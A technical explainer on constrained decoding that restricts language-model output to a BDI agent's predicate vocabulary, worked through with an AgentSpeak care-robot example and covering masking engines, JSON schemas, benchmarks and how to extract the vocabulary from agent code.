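# Constrained decoding to a fixed predicate vocabulary in BDI agents that use language models

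## What is a BDI agent, and why connect a language model to it?

A belief-desire-intention agent (BDI agent) is a program that chooses its actions by symbolic reasoning over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are statements about its surroundings and itself, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) lists Mars rovers, Earth-orbiting satellites and robot arms for processing nuclear waste among the machines that BDI agents have controlled.

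A BDI agent works on symbols rather than the sentences people speak. A hybrid BDI agent therefore uses a language model to turn text or other input into beliefs or goals, while symbolic rules still choose the actions. Without constraints, the model can write symbols that the agent's rules don't use. Constrained decoding can prevent this. At each step of generation, it excludes every token (a word or a fragment of one) that would break a given grammar. If the grammar generates only symbols that the agent's rules use, the model cannot write any others. This matters most to engineers who want to prove things about the agent's decisions, because such proofs depend on assumptions about the inputs the program can receive.

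The BDI model began in philosophy, with Michael Bratman's account of how people make plans and stick to them. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System brought it into software in 1987. It ran plans that a programmer had written beforehand, because working out a new plan can take too much computation for a machine with deadlines. Rao (1996) then reduced the approach to a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak. He argued that the logics theorists used to specify BDI agents were too complex for theorem proving or model checking, and that theory and working systems had diverged as a result. Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, is still in use; *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) models its robot in Jason.

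### A care robot in AgentSpeak

Take a care robot in a home with two residents, alice and bob, and two rooms, kitchen and bedroom. Its rules use four predicates:

```
in(P,R)            person P is in room R
fallen(P)          person P has fallen
fire(R)            there is a fire in room R
refuses_help(P)    person P refuses help
```

A name that starts with a capital letter is a variable, and a lower-case name is a constant. An agent's predicate vocabulary is the finite list of predicate names its rules use, together with the number and types of each predicate's arguments and the permitted constants. A literal is a predicate applied to arguments, or the negation of one. With two persons and two rooms, this vocabulary allows ten positive literals without variables, four for `in` and two for each of the other predicates.

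The robot has two rules. Rule 1: if P has fallen and does not refuse help, call for help. Rule 2: if there is a fire in R and P is in R, evacuate P, even if P refuses help. In AgentSpeak they become three plans:

```
+fallen(P) : not refuses_help(P) <- call_help(P).
+fire(R)   : in(P,R)             <- evacuate(P).
+in(P,R)   : fire(R)             <- evacuate(P).
```

Each plan has three parts. The triggering event comes first, where a plus sign means the agent has just added the belief and a minus sign would mean it has just dropped it. The context follows the colon and is a condition that the agent's current beliefs must satisfy. The body follows the arrow and lists the steps to carry out. Rule 2 needs two plans because the agent may learn either fact last. The fire may start while Alice is in the kitchen, or Alice may walk into a kitchen that is already burning.

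The plan bodies here contain only actions, but plan bodies can also contain goals. An exclamation mark before a predicate gives the agent the goal of bringing that state about, and a question mark gives it the goal of looking something up among its beliefs. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learns of a concert. If the agent likes the artist, one plan gives it the goal of booking tickets. That goal triggers a second plan, in which the agent looks up the venue's phone number and calls.

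### From a literal to an action

Someone now tells the robot, "Alice slipped in the kitchen but says she's fine and wants nobody called." A faithful translation into symbols accurately expresses as much of the sentence as the vocabulary allows and adds nothing. Here it consists of in(alice,kitchen), fallen(alice) and refuses_help(alice). The robot has no predicate for being fine, so the translation can omit that remark and still be faithful. Translating "slipped" as "fallen" takes some judgement.

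Suppose the three literals arrive in one message. The agent adds them to its belief base, which stores everything it currently believes, and each addition creates an event. Then the reasoning cycle starts. In Jason, the agent handles one event and executes at most one action per cycle, according to *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016). Say it picks the event +fallen(alice).

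First the agent looks for relevant plans, those whose triggering event unifies with the event at hand. Two expressions unify if some substitution for their variables makes them identical. The operator and the predicate name have to be the same, and so does the number of arguments; a variable may take any value, and a constant matches only itself. So +fallen(P) unifies with +fallen(alice) under the substitution P = alice, and neither of the other two plans matches. Next the agent keeps only the applicable plans, those whose context follows from its beliefs under that substitution. Leaving out annotations about where a belief came from, Vieira and colleagues' definitions amount to this, for a plan library ps, an event te, a belief base bs and substitutions θ and θ′:

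```
RelPlans(ps, te) = { (p, θ)    | p in ps, and te matches trigger(p)θ }
AppPlans(bs, R)  = { (p, θ'∘θ) | (p, θ) in R, and bs entails context(p)θθ' }
```

From the applicable plans the agent selects one, which becomes an intention, and it then executes a step of one of its current intentions. (It selects a single plan under a single substitution, so with both residents in a burning kitchen the fire plan above would evacuate only one of them. A deployed program would loop over everyone in the room. The example ignores this.)

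The context of rule 1 is a negation. AgentSpeak uses negation as failure, so "not refuses_help(alice)" holds exactly when the belief base does not entail refuses_help(alice). The message added refuses_help(alice) to the belief base, so the context fails and the robot calls nobody, as Alice wished. If a fire then breaks out in the kitchen, +fire(kitchen) makes rule 2 relevant and the belief in(alice,kitchen) makes it applicable. The robot evacuates Alice despite her refusal because rule 2 does not include refuses_help.

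The robot has heard nothing about Bob's wishes, so under the same convention it calls for help as soon as fallen(bob) arrives. That default seems right for a care robot, but the belief base is the same whether Bob wants help, has not been asked, or refused in a sentence that was mistranslated. Jason has a second, strong negation for things the agent believes to be false, but rule 1 does not use it. The order of arrival also matters. If fallen(alice) had arrived in a separate message, the robot could have called for help before it learned of the refusal.

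### What it means to model-check such a program

Testing runs a program on some inputs. Model checking explores every reachable state of a program to decide whether a stated property holds in all its runs. A state of the care robot comprises its beliefs, its waiting events and its current intentions, and wherever several things could happen next, the checker follows each of them. A natural property to check would be: whenever the agent believes fallen(P) and does not believe refuses_help(P), it eventually calls for help for P. If beliefs can be withdrawn as well as added, the three plans above fail this check. Alice falls and refuses help, the robot handles the event and does nothing, and later she changes her mind, so that the robot drops refuses_help(alice). It now believes that she has fallen and no longer that she refuses, but nothing has triggered rule 1 again. A checker would return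 this run as a counterexample, and the programmer could repair the program with a fourth plan, triggered by the withdrawal of the refusal:

```
-refuses_help(P) : fallen(P) <- call_help(P).
```

A checker can work on a separate model of the system or on the program itself. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that the second method requires a way to produce every execution of the program, which a modified virtual machine does for Java programs. *Gwendolen* (Muller and Dennis, 2008) describes a BDI language implemented on Java classes made for this kind of checking. The language's checker, AJPF, examines the code that the agent will later run. The properties it checks concern what the agent believes and decides. One example, from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell,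 2022), is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property while in the wrong room. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) points out that beliefs are only the agent's view of its environment, and that this view may be partial or inaccurate.

### Where the language model sits

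The plans above can't use the sentence about Alice until a person or program translates it into literals. Older approaches required either the user to write in the agents' own message language, which almost nobody would tolerate, or the designer to attach an intent-based chatbot such as Google's Dialogflow, which needs training data for each domain. A language model can handle ordinary wording without that training data.

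Some designs give the model a much larger role. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a generation of agents in which the language model has become the "cognitive core" and also does the planning. They note that a new fact can be added to a classical knowledge base and kept there in an explicit, editable form. A language model has no equivalent operation, because a fact in the prompt lasts only for the session and retraining is expensive. Its reasoning also cannot be traced step by step, as the care robot's choice between plans can. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore confine learned components to narrower functions, such as classifying images, and leave the high-level decisions to a BDI agent.

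In the hybrid architecture, the language model sits between the user and the symbolic core, which consists of the belief base, plans and selection rules that the model checker examines. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando present ChatBDI, a system of this kind that they built for agents written in Jason. When a person types a sentence, ChatBDI classifies it as a statement, question or request, finds the literal in the agent's code closest to it in meaning, and has a language model adapt that literal to the sentence. The agent then receives a message in the same form that another agent would send. A "tell" message adds a belief, and an "achieve" message adds a goal. ChatBDI does not change the agents' source code.

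Other projects divide the work similarly. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), the language model translates between sentences and symbols for a cognitive agent at the centre of the robot, though the project had done little of the integration when the paper was written. *ABDA-NL* (2026) does the same in a program that weighs legal-style arguments for and against a claim. The model proposes formal statements, the program accepts only those that use declared symbols, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them.

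### What goes wrong when the model writes freely

Suppose an unconstrained model renders Alice's fall as has_fallen(alice), which any human reader would accept. The agent adds the belief, which creates the event +has_fallen(alice), and looks for a plan whose trigger unifies with it. The names fallen and has_fallen differ, so no plan is relevant, and under Vieira and colleagues' semantics the agent discards the event. They note that real interpreters usually start a plan-failure routine instead, but a belief that arrives from outside has no intention behind it that could fail. The agent also discards events in normal operation. The correct literal refuses_help(alice), for example, triggers no plan and is used only in the context of rule 1, so the lack of a relevant plan does not show that a predicate is misspelt.

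In Alice's case the slip happens to do no harm, since she wanted nobody called. Had she asked for help, she would have stayed on the floor. Other slips have other effects:

| The model writes | Effect on the care robot |
|---|---|
| has_fallen(alice) | No plan matches, so the robot never calls for help |
| fallen(alice), declines_help(alice) | Rule 1 finds no refuses_help(alice) and calls for help against her wishes |
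| fallen(alice,kitchen) | Two arguments do not unify with one, so the robot does nothing |
| fallen(Alice) | The capital makes Alice a variable, and a belief may not contain variables |
| fallen(kitchen) | P = kitchen unifies, and the robot calls for help for a room |

The second row is the most awkward because, under negation as failure, an unrecognised word leads the agent to act. The last row shows that a vocabulary has to include argument types, because unification does not check them.

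Such slips are common in practice. *NL2LOGIC* (2026), a system for translating sentences into first-order logic, notes that directly prompting a language model for logical code often yields syntax errors, hallucinations or undeclared variables. Gatti and colleagues tested this for BDI agents on sentences from ten domains, ranging from banking to a domestic robot. On average, their models produced exactly the right message content 25.2% of the time, and the best model reached 45%. These were small models running on a laptop, and the scoring was strict enough to count wrong capitals or quotation marks as failures, though a simple clean-up step could repair those. But the models also got predicate names wrong, even though they had been given literals with the right name. Showing a model the vocabulary makes the right name more likely, but to rule out wrong names, the designer has to restrict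 which tokens the model can pick during generation.

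## How does constrained decoding keep a model inside a fixed vocabulary?

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it can produce (about 128,000 in Llama 3.1), and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software running the model either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

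Constrained decoding intervenes after the model has computed its scores and before the software picks a token. It works out the mask, the list of tokens allowed at this step, and sets every other logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. A token belongs to the mask if the text so far, with that token added, can still grow into a complete output that the grammar accepts. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, put the result in one formula. For a prompt x, a text so far y and a mask M(y), the new probability of an allowed token is its old probability divided by the sum over all allowed tokens:

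```
P'(v | x, y) = P(v | x, y) / Σ P(u | x, y)     if v is in M(y); the sum runs over all u in M(y)
P'(v | x, y) = 0                               otherwise
```

Suppose the care robot's model has written `in(alice,kitchen)` and a comma, so another literal must follow. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to `has` (the start of `has_fallen`), 0.30 to `fall`, 0.12 to `in`, 0.06 to `refuses` and 0.02 to `fire`, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens. Only `fall`, `in`, `refuses` and `fire` can begin a predicate the robot knows, so the decoder masks everything else and divides these four probabilities by their sum, 0.50, to get 0.60, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. Masking preserves the ratios between allowed tokens within a single step, so `fall` is still five times as likely as `refuses`. It can still distort the probabilities of whole outputs, because it doesn't account for the probability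 of the text that must follow each token.

The arithmetic is trivial. The difficulty is finding M(y) quickly, since the obvious method tries every token against the grammar at every step.

### Compiling a regular expression into a finite-state machine

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, moved most of that work to before generation starts. Their method is the basis of Outlines, an open-source library. It starts from a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. This one matches the robot's ten literals and nothing else:

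```
in\((alice|bob),(kitchen|bedroom)\)|(fallen|refuses_help)\((alice|bob)\)|fire\((kitchen|bedroom)\)
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, and a backslash marks a bracket as an ordinary character. Standard algorithms turn such a pattern into a finite-state machine, which reads a string character by character and moves from state to state. In the part for fallen, the machine starts in state 0 and reaches state 7 after reading the seven characters of "fallen(". From there, an "a" leads towards alice and a "b" towards bob, and the machine accepts no other character.

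The model writes tokens rather than single characters, and a token may start in the middle of a name. Outlines therefore tries each token from every state of the machine that can read its first character. The token "ice" fits only in the state after "fallen(al", so it goes on the list for that state. The result is an index from states to permitted tokens. During generation, the library looks up the list for the current state, applies it as a mask, lets the model pick a token, and advances the machine by that token's characters. The lookup takes constant time on average, however many tokens the model has.

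Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a model whose vocabulary is five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model picks ".2", the number already has a decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain.

### Stack machines, and tokens that straddle two symbols

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth. The care robot's literals never nest, but JSON objects and logical formulas such as not(and(p,or(q,r))) can. Describing such nesting requires a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to one another and to themselves. A machine that recognises such a grammar needs a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out.

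*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used engine of this kind. The engine turns each grammar rule into a small automaton whose edges either read characters or call another rule. When an edge calls a rule, the engine pushes the place to return to onto a stack, then pops it when that rule is complete. If the grammar permits more than one reading of the same text, the engine keeps several stacks in parallel and allows any token that at least one of them accepts.

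An engine can't prepare a separate mask for every possible stack, because a stack can grow without limit. Often it doesn't need to, because the position inside the current rule determines whether a token fits. The exceptions are tokens that run past the end of a rule. For example, the robot's grammar may have a rule for persons, and the model's vocabulary may include the token "bob)", which combines a name and a closing bracket. This token is valid after "fallen(" but not after "in(", where a comma and a room must follow the person. In both cases the machine is at the start of the person rule, and only the stack beneath records which predicate called it. Willard and Louf give a Python example in which the token "oo(", coming after "def f", both completes the name foo and opens the parameter list. An engine that checked tokens one grammar symbol at a time would either reject such tokens, forcing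 the model to use token sequences it rarely produces, or accept invalid ones.

XGrammar marks most tokens in advance as always accepted or always rejected at each position in each grammar rule, and checks the rest against the full stack during generation. For Llama 3.1 and the grammar of JSON, Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 tokens out of 128,000 that needed the full check. They then computed which characters can follow each rule, which let them reject all but 120 of those tokens in advance. In the robot's grammar, only a comma or a closing parenthesis can follow a person's name, so this step would reject a token like "bob]" but leave "bob)" for the full check. Together with other optimisations, these steps cut the time to compute one mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018.

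Tuccio, Bulla and colleagues (2025), in *GRAMMAR-LLM*, avoid straddling by writing the grammar in tokens from the start. They wanted grammars in which the next symbol always determines the rule, because a machine can then process them in linear time with a single stack. A grammar that offers "uncertain" and "undefined" has this property when its symbols are words, but loses it if the model splits the words into "un" plus "certain" and "un" plus "defined", because both alternatives then begin with the same token. Their system restores the property automatically by factoring out "un" and then offering a choice between the two endings. The robot's "fallen" and "fire" would need the same treatment in a model that splits off the "f". The method can't handle ambiguous grammars, but a list of predicates doesn't need one.

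### The care robot's grammar, token by token

Here is a vocabulary grammar for the care robot, which generates only literals of its predicate vocabulary, together with a rule for combining them into a message:

```
message ::= "none" | literal ("," literal)*
literal ::= "in(" person "," room ")"
          | "fallen(" person ")"
          | "fire(" room ")"
          | "refuses_help(" person ")"
person  ::= "alice" | "bob"
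room    ::= "kitchen" | "bedroom"
```

The star means "any number of times, including zero". The grammar leaves out negated literals because the robot's rules never test for one. (The "not" in rule 1 is negation as failure, which no message has to supply.) The alternative "none" covers sentences that contain nothing the robot can represent. Without it, the mask would force the model to report a remark about the weather as a fall or a fire. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) provides evidence of this risk. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 83.6% to 60.9% on one reliability test when it was restricted to a list of tool names, probably because the list pushed it to name a tool when none was appropriate.

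To follow the masks, assume a model that knows only 19 tokens: `has`, `in`, `fall`, `en`, `fire`, `refuses`, `_help`, `none`, `(`, `(al`, `alice`, `ice`, `bob`, `bob)`, `kitchen`, `bedroom`, a comma, `)` and a marker that ends the output. It generates fallen(alice) like this:

| Text so far | Mask | What the mask keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `in`, `fall`, `fire`, `refuses`, `none` | `has`, the start of has_fallen |
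| fall | `en` | every other token |
| fallen | `(` and `(al` | the end marker, since the literal is incomplete |
| fallen( | `alice`, `bob`, `bob)` | `kitchen` and `bedroom` |
| fallen(alice | `)` | the comma, which would begin a second argument |
| fallen(alice) | the comma and the end marker | `(` and everything else |

In the third row, the model could also have picked `(al`. The next mask would then have contained only `ice`, and the final text would have been the same. Two of the six masks hold a single token, which leaves the model no choice. The model chooses which predicate to use, which person to name, and whether to add another literal, and the grammar determines the rest of the spelling. The model can still choose wrongly. If it picks `bob` in the fourth row, the robot will believe that the wrong person has fallen.

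### Three strengths of constraint

The weakest useful grammar for literals enforces general logic syntax, in which a lower-case name is followed by comma-separated arguments in brackets. A tighter grammar also fixes the predicate names and the number of arguments each one takes, but accepts any lower-case name as an argument. The robot's grammar above is tighter still because it lists the constants by type.

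| Output | General logic syntax | Fixed names and argument counts | Typed constants as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| fallen(alice | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| has_fallen(alice) | admitted | excluded | excluded |
| fallen(alice,kitchen) | admitted | excluded | excluded |
| fallen(alicia) | admitted | admitted | excluded |
| fallen(kitchen) | admitted | admitted | excluded |
| fallen(bob), when Alice fell | admitted | admitted | admitted |

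A grammar that enforces only general syntax ensures that the agent can parse the message, but nothing more. Fixing the predicate names and argument counts rules out most of the errors listed in the previous section. Typed constants also rule out type errors such as fallen(kitchen), so they are worth adding wherever the constants are known in advance.

The grammar grows slowly as constants are added, because it lists each name only once. With 50 residents and 30 rooms, `in` alone would have 1,500 possible literals, but the grammar would need only 80 names. Engines can handle far longer lists. In their *GrammarRL* experiments, Tuccio and colleagues constrained a translation task to 16,120 permitted glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language). Constraining names is harder for a robot that meets strangers, because no list contains their names.

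### The same vocabulary as a JSON schema

An engineer who runs the model on their own hardware can hand the engine a grammar directly. The makers of hosted models generally don't let customers intervene in decoding, but some accept a JSON schema, a description of which fields a JSON object must have and which values each may take. A first attempt at the robot's schema might look like this:

```
{ "type": "object",
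  "properties": {
    "predicate": { "enum": ["in", "fallen", "fire", "refuses_help"] },
    "args": { "type": "array", "minItems": 1, "maxItems": 2,
              "items": { "enum": ["alice", "bob", "kitchen", "bedroom"] } } },
  "required": ["predicate", "args"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

The keyword "enum" lists the permitted values. Every word in this schema comes from the robot's vocabulary, but the schema accepts the predicate "fallen" with the argument "kitchen" because the two enumerations are independent. It also accepts fallen(alice,kitchen) and in(kitchen,alice). With four predicates and 20 possible argument lists (four with one argument, 16 with two), the schema accepts 80 objects, only ten of which correspond to literals the robot can use.

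The remedy is to write one alternative per predicate, each with its own typed fields:

```
{ "type": "array", "maxItems": 10,
  "items": { "anyOf": [
    { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "predicate": { "enum": ["in"] },
                      "person": { "enum": ["alice", "bob"] },
                      "room": { "enum": ["kitchen", "bedroom"] } },
      "required": ["predicate", "person", "room"], "additionalProperties": false },
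    { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "predicate": { "enum": ["fallen"] },
                      "person": { "enum": ["alice", "bob"] } },
      "required": ["predicate", "person"], "additionalProperties": false },
    { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "predicate": { "enum": ["fire"] },
                      "room": { "enum": ["kitchen", "bedroom"] } },
      "required": ["predicate", "room"], "additionalProperties": false },
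    { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "predicate": { "enum": ["refuses_help"] },
                      "person": { "enum": ["alice", "bob"] } },
      "required": ["predicate", "person"], "additionalProperties": false }
  ] } }
```

The empty array replaces "none", and a few lines of code turn each object into a literal. Apart from the limit of ten literals per message, this schema is equivalent to the grammar. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion that shows why. It turns an object with fixed fields into a chain of grammar rules and "anyOf" into a choice between rules, which reproduces the four lines for `literal`. Once the model has written "fallen", only the second alternative remains, and the mask allows no token that leads to "kitchen".

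The same structure is routine in tool calling, where a model outputs a call to a function and a program runs it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, built their engine around this structure, in which the tool's name determines the schema for its arguments. *GRAMMAR-LLM* used a similar structure to make a model sort research abstracts into one of seven fields and then into one of 134 subfields, with the grammar allowing only the subfields of the chosen field.

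Field order has no meaning in JSON, so a faithful grammar would allow every order. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *DConstrain* that a context-free grammar for an object with k required fields in free order must grow exponentially with k. Their decoder records which fields it has already written instead of listing every order in the grammar. The robot's objects have at most three fields, so an engine could easily handle either approach. Fixing the order with the predicate first is still sensible, because the model then commits to a predicate before it picks the arguments.

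### Prompting, and checking afterwards

Listing the vocabulary in the prompt is simpler than masking, but it can't rule out wrong names. In the abstract-sorting task, the prompt gave all the permitted labels and the output format. Tuccio and colleagues found that, with prompting alone, Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters produced valid output at best 27%, 69% and 85% of the time. With the grammar, all three reached 100%.

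Newer small models do better. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, each with a JSON schema. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fitted their schemas, depending on the model, and all of them did with either Outlines or XGrammar. Even Qwen3-4B, which scored 100% without constraints, needs the mask if someone wants to prove a property of the agent, because the proof requires that no ill-formed message ever arrives, and 14 successes can't guarantee that.

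A checker that runs after the model can give that assurance too. It compares each output with the grammar, passes on what fits and sends the rest back for another attempt. ABDA-NL, the argument-weighing program from the previous section, filters its model's proposals in a similar way. Filtering and masking both keep anything outside the vocabulary from reaching the agent, but they differ in how long they take and how likely they are to produce no answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 85%, the model needs 1.2 attempts on average and has a 0.3% chance of failing three times in a row, compared with 3.7 attempts and a 39% chance at 27%. A care robot can't keep retrying while someone lies on the floor, so its designer would have to decide what happens when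 the attempts run out.

Assuming that retries are independent probably overstates how often they succeed. Chavan repeated the unconstrained runs at three temperatures (settings for how randomly the software picks tokens), with three samples each, and the failures were stable. A model that writes has_fallen once will tend to write it again unless the retry changes the prompt. One advantage of retrying is that valid outputs keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, whereas masking can shift these.

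### How completely engines support a schema

The guarantee depends on how accurately the engine translates the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on nearly 10,000 schemas from real software, recording whether the engine accepted each schema and whether the model's output was then valid. It also ran the four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, one for each feature or group of features, and counted the categories in which each engine let at least one invalid object through.

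| Engine | Function-call schemas: accepted, valid output | Schemas with 100 to 500 fields: accepted, valid output | Categories with an invalid object let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98%, 96% | 60%, 41% | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 98%, 95% | 61%, 39% | 7 |
| Outlines | 99%, 95% | 47%, 3% | 8 |
| XGrammar | 100%, 93% | 69%, 28% | 38 |
| OpenAI | 89%, 89% | 9%, 9% | not tested |
| No constraint | valid output 90% | valid output 13% | not applicable |

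Google's Gemini accepted 86% of the function-call schemas and produced valid output for all those it accepted. On most of the other collections it accepted under 1%. These figures are weak evidence about today's versions, because they describe the products of early 2025 and the open-source engines ran with a model of only one billion parameters. Some failures were timeouts, since Geng and colleagues stopped any run after 40 seconds. Outlines often needed longer than that for arrays and enumerations, and the robot's schema contains both.

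How the engines failed matters more than how they ranked. OpenAI's service rejected most complicated schemas but followed the ones it accepted almost perfectly. XGrammar accepted nearly everything in the test suite but failed to enforce part of the schema in 38 categories. For an agent with a verified core, a rejected schema is the better failure, because the engineer notices it at once and can write a simpler one. An engine that silently ignored part of the robot's schema could let fallen(kitchen) through while everyone assumed it was excluded.

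Later tests had better results, but on easier or different material. Outlines and XGrammar both reached 100% on Chavan's 14 schemas, which were written by hand for the study. Cao and colleagues tested their engine with diffusion language models, which fill in several positions at once, so two tokens can each be legal but clash with each other. The engine compiled every schema in a well-known function-calling benchmark and produced only valid output, while a finite-state baseline compiled between 71% and 86% of the schemas.

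A general benchmark can't test every object that a typical schema permits because, as Geng and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many. The robot's vocabulary has only ten literals, so an engineer can confirm that the engine can produce each one. The engineer can also check every literal the engine generates against the list before the agent sees it. This second check takes a few lines of code and catches any fault in the engine's translation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

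### What the mask costs

Constrained decoding no longer slows generation much. On a data-centre GPU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Dong and colleagues measured 6.2 milliseconds per token without XGrammar and 6.3 with it. The CPU computes the mask while the GPU runs the model, so the two hardly delay each other. Constraints can also save time, because when the mask allows only one token, an engine can write it without running the model. Guidance does this, and on function-call schemas it took 6.4 milliseconds per token, against 15.4 for the unconstrained model in the same test.

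Compiling the grammar takes longer in some engines than in others. Chavan measured 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema for XGrammar and an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds for Outlines, with a worst case of 19.5 seconds. This delay matters most for services that receive a new set of tools with every request. XGrammar-2 cut compilation for tool calling from over a second to about 10 milliseconds by reusing parts that different grammars share, and Li and colleagues put the remaining gap to unconstrained generation at no more than 6%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the token-by-token checks with a single check of the stack at each step, and reports masks up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas. A BDI agent gains little from these improvements because its vocabulary changes only when someone rewrites its rules or a new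 resident moves in, so it can compile the grammar once and reuse it until then.

### Outputs that never reach the end of the grammar

A mask ensures that the text can still become a legal message at every step. It doesn't ensure that the model gets there. The sampling procedure in Willard and Louf's paper, like most software that runs language models, stops after a set maximum number of tokens whether or not the end marker has appeared. Suppose it stops at this point:

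```
in(alice,kitchen),fallen(alice),refuses_h
```

If a parser kept the two complete literals and dropped the fragment, the robot would receive the report that Alice has fallen without her refusal, and would call for help against her wishes. The program that receives the output therefore has to discard the whole message and ask again. The engineer can also prevent the problem. The JSON schema above allows at most ten literals per message, so there is a longest possible message, and the engineer can set the token limit above its length.

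Refusals need separate treatment. Many models have learned to decline certain requests in ordinary prose, which the robot's grammar doesn't allow. A model running locally under the mask therefore can't decline, and will produce a literal or "none" instead. A hosted service that lets its model refuse has to send text that doesn't fit the schema, and the receiving program must check for this before parsing. The agent should not treat the result as "none" in either case, because "none" means that the sentence contained nothing the robot could use, and a sentence that the model refused to translate may well have reported a fall.

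## Where does the vocabulary come from, and what have BDI systems built?

The care robot's grammar lists only four predicates, two people and two rooms, so a programmer could write the list by hand. An agent with hundreds of plans needs a more dependable source of names, because the model can't report anything whose name is missing from the list. A designer can extract the names from the agent's own program or take them from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them.

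### Extracting names from the program

Gatti and colleagues describe the extraction algorithm in ChatBDI, the natural-language interface for Jason agents. It starts with every literal in the agent's belief base, then adds every belief that appears as a plan's trigger or in its context. In the care robot's original three plans, the triggers yield `fallen`, `fire` and `in`, and the contexts yield `refuses_help`, `in` and `fire`. An algorithm that read only the triggers would miss `refuses_help`, so if Alice fell and refused help, the grammar would give the model no way to write the refusal.

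The published pseudo-code doesn't read plan bodies. A body can contain a goal to look something up, such as the venue's phone number in the concert example. If no trigger or context mentions phone numbers and the belief base doesn't contain one yet, the algorithm misses the phone-number predicate. An extractor that supplies a mask should read the bodies too.

Extraction gives each predicate's name and number of arguments, but only some of the argument types. AgentSpeak variables have no declared type, and a variable's name means nothing outside its own plan. Within a plan, a shared variable links the types of two arguments. The plan `+fire(R) : in(P,R)` uses R in both literals, so the argument of `fire` and the second argument of `in` must be the same kind of thing. Rule 1 likewise links `fallen` and `refuses_help`. But none of the three plans uses `in` together with `fallen`, so nothing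 in the program shows that both apply to persons. The designer has to declare that and supply the constants, such as alice and the kitchen, which don't appear in the plans.

Extraction can also return too much. If a smoke detector is supposed to supply `fire`, the designer may want to leave that predicate out of the grammar so that a mistranslated joke can't trigger an evacuation. But then a resident who smells smoke can't report it to the robot. The designer can't tell from the program which of these problems is worse.

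### Keeping the grammar in step with the plans

If a programmer renames `fallen` to `has_fallen` throughout the plans but forgets to update the grammar, a report that Alice has fallen still reaches the agent as `fallen(alice)`. No plan matches, and the robot does nothing. An unconstrained model might sometimes have written the new name, but the mask built from the old grammar prevents that.

If the programmer adds a plan for `choking(P)` without updating the grammar, the model must output "none" or some other literal, perhaps `fallen(alice)`, when it receives a report of choking. Deleting a plan without updating the grammar is less serious, because the literal still in the grammar at worst adds a belief that no rule uses.

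Generating the grammar from the source code whenever the code changes avoids all this, provided the plans change only in the source code. In Jason, plans can also change while the program runs, because one agent can send another a new plan in a "tellHow" message. ChatBDI handles this by asking an agent for its literals again each time a user writes to it. A masked system could do the same, but it would have to recompile its grammar after every change, which takes milliseconds in XGrammar and could take seconds in Outlines.

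ChatBDI obtains the literals by using "tellHow". An interpreter agent sends every other agent a few additional plans, which list the recipient's literals and plans and handle messages it can't process. The source files don't change, so the running agents contain plans that are missing from those files. Gatti and colleagues mention security concerns about this. It also matters for verification, since model checking the original program doesn't cover the added plans. An engineer who wants a verified agent can extract the vocabulary from the source file before deployment, without modifying the running agent.

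### Taking names from an ontology

The idea of restricting a model to the names in a knowledge base comes from a task called closed information extraction. The system must extract every fact in a text that the knowledge base can express, as triplets of subject, relation and object. Each subject and object must be one of the knowledge base's entities, and each relation one of its relations. Open information extraction lets the system use any words. It is easier, but as with `has_fallen`, a program can't use the triplets until someone has matched them to known names.

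Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues (2021), in *GenIE*, trained a model for the closed task with 5.9 million entities and 857 relations from the Wikidata database. They stored the names in prefix tries, trees in which each path from the root spells one permitted name. A single trie for whole triplets would have been too large, since that many entities and relations allow about 3 × 10^16 triplets. They therefore used one trie for entities and one for relations, which together took about 200 megabytes. A higher-level rule switches between the two as the model moves from subject to relation to object. The care robot's grammar has the same two levels, with a rule for each literal and separate lists for persons and rooms.

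The constraint improved GenIE's accuracy only slightly, because the model had already learned the names in training. On their main dataset, Josifoski and colleagues measured an F1 of 68.9 with the constraint and 66.2 without it. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted triplets that are correct) with recall (the share of correct triplets that the system finds).

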